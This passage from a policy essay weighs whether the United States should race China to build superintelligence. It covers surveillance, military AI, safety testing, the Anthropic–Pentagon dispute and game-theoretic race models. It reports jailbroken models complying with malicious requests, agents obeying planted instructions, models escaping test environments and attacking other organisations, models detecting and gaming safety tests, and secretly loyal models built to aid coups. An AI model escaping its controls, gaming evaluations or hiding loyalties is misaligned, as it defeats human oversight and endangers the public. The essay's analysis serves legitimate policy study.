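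The best-documented use of AI for repression in China is in Xinjiang, where the government has detained around a million Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and official records, and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's mobile app in 2019 and found that using an unusually large amount of electricity or avoiding the front door could count as suspicious. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

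But Xinjiang does not yet show that AI lets a government repress people with fewer enforcers. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted around 100,000 police and other security jobs advertised there in about a year from August 2016. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. Officers entered much of the platform's data by hand. The police used AI to identify whom to look for, but people still did the searching, questioning and guarding.

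Some statistical evidence suggests that the technology works elsewhere in China too. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. They found that police bought more of it after protests and that later protests were less common. Their data cover cameras and face matching, which use much simpler AI than a frontier model.

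Language models can take over another part of the work, reading what people write. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police. The same year, OpenAI said it had banned a user apparently linked to the Chinese government who had asked ChatGPT, an American model, to help plan a system for comparing travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs.

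China could do all of this without leading in AI. The United States was well ahead when China built the Xinjiang surveillance system, and a surveillance centre in the regional capital ran on Intel and Nvidia chips. The robot police that Aschenbrenner fears would need far better AI than exists today, but China could build them even if the United States developed that AI first. An American lead would protect Chinese citizens only if the United States used it to stop the Chinese government from doing these things, and few supporters of the race propose that.

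### Surveillance technology abroad

China already sells AI surveillance tools widely. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found them in at least 75 countries, with Chinese companies supplying 63 of those countries and American companies 32. The customers included many democracies. His count is weak evidence of how governments used what they bought, since it includes traffic camera systems as well as tools for tracking dissidents.

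A few sales helped autocrats. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. In Uganda, the employees reportedly gave the police access to the messages of Bobi Wine, a singer who was running against the president.

Beraja and his colleagues also studied whether such sales change the buyers' politics. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest, but the same was not true of their AI purchases from the United States. These purchases from China coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. The imports may have contributed to that decline, but a president who faces protests may buy cameras and weaken the courts for the same reason. The evidence that China supplies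 governments that want to repress people is much stronger than the evidence that its exports make governments repressive.

The House Homeland Security Committee calls China's release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and says China has started to make money from it. Its report compares the models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. A downloaded model is easier to replace than a telephone mast, and its maker can't switch it off, but a government that builds its public services around Chinese AI may still find it expensive to switch.

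A country can export AI without leading in it, as long as it offers a good product at a low price. A lead would make it easier to sell to governments that can afford the best systems. An American ban on superintelligence would still let American companies sell the models and cameras they already make, so China wouldn't immediately have these markets to itself.

### From a better model to military power

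Military harm depends much more directly on a lead, because military power is relative. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that if Chinese AI projects led and avoided losing control of their systems, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks Amodei asserted this more than he demonstrated it. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

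There is little public evidence of how far China's military has got with AI. Its strategists hope "intelligentised" forces will let it catch up with the United States and eventually pass it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 contracts for AI equipment among some 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. Autonomous vehicles were the largest category. In 2025 Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Anthropic says China's military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with cyberattacks.

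A purchase order or an exhibition does not show that a weapon works in combat. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, takes a fairly hawkish view of Chinese AI. Even so, it concludes that although Chinese models could support intelligence analysis and operational planning, the military has not widely deployed them, partly because they use too much power and respond too slowly.

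In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive, comparing it to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could produce a similar mismatch.

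By Aschenbrenner's numbers, military technology would advance at least ten times as fast as it does now. At exactly ten times, a lead of two to three years in AI would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the lead the coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. A seven-month lead would equal about six years. Aschenbrenner thinks that months could be enough if AI improved itself very rapidly, and that the leader might even be able to find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. As Sheehan told Thompson, specialists in nuclear security find that hard to believe. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition.

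An invention also has to reach the armed forces. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their site AI Snake Oil in 2025 that people adopt AI much more slowly than companies improve it, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also looked at about 50 uses of AI to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades.

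Suppose China reaches some capability *L* months before the United States and needs *C* months to get it into service, while the United States needs *U* months. Chinese forces will then have it first by

*L* + *U* − *C* months.

If China developed a new AI system seven months before the United States but took two years to field it, while the United States took one, American forces would have theirs five months before Chinese forces did. The speed of adoption can matter more than a small lead in models. But in the earlier table, China is 23 to 53 months ahead after five years of a unilateral American ban if it keeps up at least half its present speed. China would have to adopt AI much more slowly than the United States to lose the advantage of a lead that large.

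Armies at war may also adopt AI faster than civilian institutions do. Hospitals are cautious because they are held responsible for every patient they harm, but a losing army will try almost anything. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new capability in weeks. This is most plausible for hacking, because the weapon is software and needs no factory. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Chinese intelligence could have used those bugs before anyone fixed them.

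For hacking, there is also evidence about how far test results carry over to real operations. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. But the network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Real armed forces have people trying to detect intruders, as well as backups and ways to operate without the network.

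Drones are different because, as Bauschard points out, building them takes minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, so the ranking of a country's AI models is a poor guide to the strength of its air force. He offers this as a reason to worry less, but China makes most of the world's small drones. It could probably turn a good design into a large fleet faster than the United States could, so a Chinese lead might be more dangerous than an American lead of the same length.

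No one has yet shown how a lead of several months would let China dominate a nuclear-armed country. The risk of domination is harder to dismiss if China leads by several years in systems that can do their own research. Of the harms Anthropic mentions, this is the strongest reason to oppose a permanent unilateral ban. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears these systems may escape human control but assumes they would obey China's generals. If they did not, the generals would be in as much danger as everyone else.

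### Safety in Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies publish very little about the safety of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers from 2021 to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 had published safety results for that specific model, and only nine had them by launch day. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, though the leading ones publish safety reports for many of their major models. Chinese companies may also run tests they don't publish.

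American government testers have found weak safeguards in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's restrictions. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. AI agents running on it were also 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions that attackers planted to divert them from the user's task.

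By July 2026, tests of Chinese models' safeguards had produced mixed results. When CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the model refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the publicly known attacks took control of its agents. But it refused none of the ten tasks to build a working exploit, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting such hacking tasks. On this evidence, Zhipu has closed part of the gap in safeguards that DeepSeek showed a year earlier.

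A simple count of refusals can mistake censorship for caution, as it would have with DeepSeek V4 Flash. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, found that the model complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims, but only 18% when the claims were criticisms of China that had appeared in mainstream reporting or human rights documents.

Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, because users can remove them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The model was months behind the best American ones, so this harm does not depend on a Chinese lead, but it would probably be worse if the world's best models were free to download.

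Chinese companies may stop giving away their best models before China takes the lead. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict overseas use of models that officials consider "world-leading". Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker hacking abilities, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. These limits should make Chinese models less useful to criminals, but they could also leave the Chinese state with hacking tools that nobody else can examine.

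Chinese law is stricter than American law in some respects. Companies in China must register public AI services before launch, and rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The United States has no general federal law requiring AI companies to disclose such incidents. But SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. The Chinese framework that warns about deceptive AI is voluntary, and nothing requires companies to test for dangerous abilities as their models improve.

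The most serious AI escapes disclosed in 2026 happened at American companies. Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents got past their controls during tests and attacked other organisations. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for similar cases. The papers described agents exploiting network access they already had and sometimes crashing internal systems. None reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or causing an incident at another organisation.

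That record might not mean much. Chinese companies have to tell the government about serious incidents but don't have to tell the public. Zhipu used to keep a public list of security flaws its model had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Chinese models have become almost as good as American ones at noticing when they are in a safety test (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). Testers in both countries will find it harder to tell how such models behave outside tests.

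The risk of losing control of superintelligence depends on who builds it first. If the United States stopped, Chinese developers would encounter each new danger first, without American safety methods to adopt or failures to learn from. They publish less and have tested worse, so they would probably handle those dangers less well than American companies. How much worse is uncertain, because no American company has shown that it could control a superintelligence either.

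## Whether a lead by democracies would keep AI to liberal values

Premise 4 compares an American lead with a Chinese one, so it depends on what each would bring. In 2026, two disputes between Anthropic and the US government gave some reason to doubt that AI built in a free country will serve freedom, which people who want democracies to lead often assume.

### The argument for democratic leadership

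Aschenbrenner makes the most ambitious version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness. He says nobody knows for certain what the right values are, so he wants a political system that lets people experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. He worries that a dictator with superintelligence could permanently end such a system, so his objection to dictators doesn't rest only on the belief that "our values are better".

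He also thinks a lead would give developers time to work on safety. They might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that they could trust their systems. If China carried on at the same speed, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, but a two-month lead would turn into a four-month lag. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. Such a deal might keep the peace, but it would leave the Communist Party in charge of China, so even a complete American victory would do little for the freedom of Chinese citizens.

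Amodei proposed an alliance of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The alliance would secure the supply of chips, gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until its opponents found it better to join than to compete. He thought democracies had to act because he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. His 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home.

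In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes an ongoing contest, with no finish line, over who shapes the rules for AI. It argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would make China more willing to cooperate on safety, while a close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip precautions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the world had to choose between an authoritarian alternative and AI led by the United States and its allies. In May 2025 OpenAI began offering to help other governments build data centres for what it called "democratic AI". Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed for American technological dominance and included a section on making frontier models protect free speech and "American values".

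All these authors stand to gain from the policies they recommend. Tighter chip controls and laws against distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic also asks Washington to promote exports of American AI, which it sells. OpenAI wants customers for its data centres. Aschenbrenner runs a fund that invests in the build-out he called for. A president can use a foreign race to fend off regulation at home. But Anthropic put its military business at risk in 2026 by refusing to drop limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, so commercial interest doesn't explain everything it does.

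### What it would take for AI to be liberal

When people say that American AI would reflect liberal values, they can mean quite different things:

- **Behaviour:** the models themselves respect people's rights, answer political questions honestly and refuse to help with repression.
- **Accountability:** courts, voters or other independent bodies can restrain the companies and officials who control the models.
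- **International rules:** agreements between states protect people's freedom and apply to powerful countries as well as weak ones.

Principled AI models and accountable government do not necessarily go together. A company could train a very principled model and then hand it to a government that no court could restrain. An accountable government could also use a model that gave biased answers.

American ownership does not guarantee good behaviour. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler. Within a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Journalists and users quickly noticed both problems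 and xAI corrected them, which is much more than happens when a Chinese model repeats the Party's line. Still, a few lines of text were enough to change the political content of a leading American model's answers, and a subtler change might have gone unnoticed.

A lead doesn't guarantee good international rules either. Aschenbrenner says the United States used its lead in nuclear weapons to create the nonproliferation regime, and calls this the only path "that's been shown to work", but the dates don't fit his account very well. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature only in 1968, after the Soviet Union had built an enormous arsenal, and the two rivals drafted it together. American power helped persuade other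 countries to sign, but the rules came from cooperation between rivals who could destroy each other.

The American government would also have to want such rules, and Trump has already rejected "globalist" regulation of AI. A bigger lead would give the United States more power to shape the rules, but it would also reduce the country's need to accept any.

### A system that nobody controls

If an American company loses control of a superintelligence, the system will pursue whatever goals its training happened to give it, even though the company was subject to the First Amendment. People who fear loss of control therefore care much less than Aschenbrenner does about which country wins.

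It helps to put this in numbers. Let *c* be the chance that a country keeps control of its superintelligence, and *a* the chance that a country in control uses it in a way that respects freedom. The chance of a free outcome is *c* × *a*. If both countries have the same chance of keeping control, then an American lead is better than a Chinese one by

*c* × (*a*<sub>US</sub> − *a*<sub>China</sub>).

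Suppose *a* is 70% for the United States and 10% for China, invented numbers chosen to favour premise 4. If control is 90% likely, an American lead rather than a Chinese one raises the chance of a free outcome by 54 percentage points. If control is only 10% likely, the gain is 6 points. In that case, raising the American chance of control from 10% to 50% would add 28 points, far more than the lead does.

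The reply is that the United States may be more careful than China. American companies publish more safety tests and their models have mostly resisted misuse better, so *c* may be higher for the United States. Aschenbrenner would add that a long lead raises *c* further, because it gives the leader time to stop and check. That holds only if the leader uses the time that way. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on American companies and officials showing restraint when stopping would lose them money or power.

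### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examined a different danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought. They point out that nobody can seize a country alone, because soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep working and enough of the public has to go along. In a democracy many of these people would refuse, and that refusal is one of the main protections against a coup. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader needs fewer people to agree.

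They describe several ways this could happen. A president could replace staff and troops with AI systems that obey him personally, then ignore a court or an election. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could behave normally until the armed forces depended on it. If the model also helped build its successors, it might pass this hidden loyalty on to them. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons. They recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems.

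Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has similar fears. He thinks trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to object to an unlawful order. He compares the AI industry to the East India Company, which took on the powers of a state, and concludes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Anthropic's answer is a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but voters have no say in it.

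The risk of a coup depends on how far one group in the United States gets ahead of everyone else in the country, so an American lead over China would not automatically make a coup easier. If four American companies stay roughly level, none of them has sole access to the most capable systems, however far behind China is. But some versions of the race would concentrate power. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the government to bring the development of AGI into a single national project. Such a project might keep secrets from China better than several companies could, but it would also put the most capable systems under one chain of command, with secrecy rules that kept out most of the people who might object.

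An AI-enabled coup in Washington could leave power more concentrated than it is in China today. China is already ruled by one party, but its leaders still depend on millions of people to carry out their orders, and a ruler who had replaced those people with AI would not.

### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

American forces first used Claude in military operations in 2024. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, later wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of US citizens and autonomous weapons, and the negotiations failed. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon said it couldn't let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon also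 said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose.

On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth named Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government could have bought another company's model instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the measures against Anthropic and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

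Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Her order allowed the Pentagon to do that. In August she ruled for Anthropic again, finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

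The appeals court in Washington disagreed about the other law, ruling 2–1 on September 25 that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law applied to the company's actions, whatever its motives. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the military considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law was aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from defence work but does not extend to the rest of the government.

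The case was still pending in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

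The government's side has a democratic argument too, so this is not simply a liberal company resisting an illiberal government. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) told the appeals court that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. If Anthropic, which nobody elected, could decide during a war which missions its software would perform, it would have a power that democracies normally keep from private firms.

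This argument is less convincing because the law does not already forbid what Anthropic feared. American agencies can legally buy personal data that people have given to private companies and analyse it in bulk. Amodei wants Congress to close this loophole because AI will make such analysis far more revealing. Until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" could include something most people would call mass surveillance. Americans' protection was a clause in one company's terms, which the Pentagon could avoid by switching to a supplier that didn't insist on one.

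The dispute also bears on the risk of coups. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build models that refuse to help anyone seize power. Under the September ruling, however, the Pentagon might exclude a company that did this, because it would be encoding restrictions into its model. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, warned that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation". The majority's fear of a vendor that alters military software should also be taken seriously, since a secretly loyal model would be an extreme example of such tampering.

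Both problems arise because either the company or the commander controls the model. Amodei suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, or training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He would also ban their use inside the United States. Congress had passed none of these measures when the courts took up the case, so judges had to settle a question about AI in warfare using laws on procurement and free speech.

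### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everybody that evening. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

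The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including a Chinese one, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also makes Fable refuse more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30. This account of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government has not published its own, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the order was an overreaction.

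The order shows that Washington can shut down an American frontier model within hours. A government worried about safety should have this power, and Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block dangerous releases. The company objected because officials followed no public procedure and gave no written reasons. The two sides then settled the matter privately. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research.

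Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and reported that OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. No evidence has emerged that officials used the June order to punish Anthropic or to change its models' politics. But an official who wanted to do so could use the same method, withholding a company's main product on security grounds, keeping the reasons secret and negotiating over its return, without passing a law or winning a case in court.

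### What other countries are asked to accept

The June order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the US government barred British as well as Chinese citizens from using the model. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and defend one another with AI. A government considering joining his coalition would have learned in June that its hospitals and banks could lose American models overnight, for reasons Washington did not have to disclose.

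Amodei also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He has China in mind, but France, India and Brazil don't have frontier companies to match the American ones either. If he is right, an American lead would leave them as outmatched as China, with only American goodwill to protect them.

The American government is also largely unaccountable to foreigners. They can't vote in American elections, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect their property abroad from American searches. American agencies may collect the messages of foreigners overseas without individual warrants, and reports in 2013 suggested that they had monitored the phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. Even the limit that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon concerned surveillance of Americans,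 so it would not have protected a Kenyan journalist.

Other countries would not necessarily prefer a Chinese lead. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India, France and Germany, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Many governments apparently want rules that bind both the United States and China, and they have little reason to support an American lead unless Washington accepts limits on itself.

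Foreigners have some ways to influence the United States that they lack with China. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to America because it gave Europeans too little protection from surveillance. Two years later President Biden created a special court to hear complaints from foreigners. The European Union could get this concession because American companies needed its market, leverage that a smaller country would have lacked.

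### Whether a democracy would correct its mistakes in time

Aschenbrenner's argument about error correction is the best reason to prefer an American lead, and the disputes of 2026 partly support it. A judge suspended the measures against Anthropic within four weeks. The company criticised the president and kept operating, reporters covered every hearing, and two of the three appeals judges gave reasons that lawyers can now publicly criticise. Jack Ma had no such recourse in 2020. After he criticised Chinese financial regulators, they halted the stock market listing of his company Ant Group, and he disappeared from public view for months.

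But democracies correct themselves slowly. American intelligence agencies secretly collected international telegrams from 1945 to 1975, and Congress passed a law on foreign intelligence surveillance only in 1978, after a Senate investigation had exposed this and other abuses. The bulk collection of Americans' phone records began in 2001. It became public in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents to the press, and Congress ended it in 2015. It is hard to imagine either correction in China, but the first took 33 years and the second took 14.

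Anthropic hopes for a lead of one to two years, but Amodei observes that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the time Congress needs to act. The abuses that Davidson and his co-authors describe are especially hard to correct late, because someone who had used AI to seize power would disable the courts, elections and newspapers that might have stopped them. An American lead is probably safer for freedom than a Chinese one, at least while the systems remain controllable and those institutions still work. How much safer depends on laws that the United States mostly hasn't passed yet. It would have to change its rules on bought data and autonomous weapons to meet Amodei's own conditions for his coalition. Congress could pass such laws without a lead over China, and during a pause as well as during a race.

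## Weighing the danger of falling behind against the danger of racing

A Chinese lead could be bad for freedom and still not be worth racing to prevent. Premise 5 holds that racing is worth it because the harm of falling behind outweighs the danger of going on. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of a similar choice during the Second World War, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) recall in *The Manhattan Trap*. When it seemed possible that an atomic bomb would destroy the atmosphere, he thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The bomb's designers could calculate before testing it that such a disaster was very unlikely. Nobody can make a similar calculation for superintelligence, so the argument depends on guesses and on what each country would do if it believed them.

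### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side would rather stop if the other stops, and continues only because it fears the other will. People who call the AI race unstoppable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Hunter Ash, for example, writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button", as quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong.

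The reply uses a simple model. If neither country builds superintelligence, both score zero. If one builds it and keeps control, that country gets the winner's score and the other gets the loser's. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first may lose control, which is a disaster for both. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and loss of control is worth −9. With a 5% chance of losing control, the United States would score as follows (China's scores are the mirror image):

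| | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0 | −1.40 |
| **US builds** | +0.50 | −0.45 |

The United States does better by building in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries end up at −0.45, although both could have had zero. Now suppose the chance of losing control is 20%:

| | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0 | −2.60 |
| **US builds** | −1.00 | −1.80 |

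The United States and China are in an assurance game, in which the United States should build advanced AI if China does but stop if China stops. Continuing alone would be foolish, because even certain victory over China is not worth a one-in-five chance of disaster.

The change comes when the probability of losing control reaches

*W*/(*W* + *D*),

where *W* is the value of winning and *D* the size of the disaster. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats nine times as a conservative figure, since losing control would probably mean extinction. One reader objected that a leader might privately value winning far more than this, since superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely.

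The formula leaves out the harm of losing to China because the United States cannot lose to a China that has really stopped. That harm does affect how confident the United States must be that China will stop. With the numbers in the second table, the United States should stop if it thinks China is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were worth −4 instead of −1, that threshold would rise to 67%. A greater danger of losing control lowers the threshold. With losing at −1, it would be 81% if that danger were 12%, and 11% if the danger were 50%.

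Katzke and Futerman argue on similar grounds that even far-from-perfect verification could support a halt. They even suggest that two governments that knew each other to be rational would need almost no enforcement. That goes too far, because rational governments can disagree about the danger. If Washington put the chance of losing control at 20% and Beijing put it at 5%, the first table would describe Beijing's choice, and China would gain by building after the United States had stopped. A stable halt requires both governments to fear loss of control, and the Chinese leadership's view is hard to judge from a few articles in Qiushi.

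*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies acceleration rather than a ban. In its model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each decides only whether to neglect safety to go faster. Cooperation becomes more stable once the expected harm from AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, but the countries may still accelerate.

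A country might also stop even if its rival carried on. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look for the point at which it would. Two of the seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper is a preprint without peer review. It assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about the technology, its formulas give these results:

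- Both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one country is ahead, it becomes more willing to pause and its rival becomes less willing. If its lead is large enough, it may pause alone while the rival races, which is close to what critics of an American ban predict.

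In this model, a country that pauses can still win, with about an 18% chance against an equally capable rival that races. "Pausing" here means developing superintelligence very carefully, whereas a country that obeyed a legal ban would have no chance of building it first. The result for the highest costs therefore supports caution during a race much more strongly than it supports a permanent unilateral ban.

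### How competition makes developers careless

These models mostly take the risk of racing as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) try to explain where it comes from. They imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

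A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins would put him near 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

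*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

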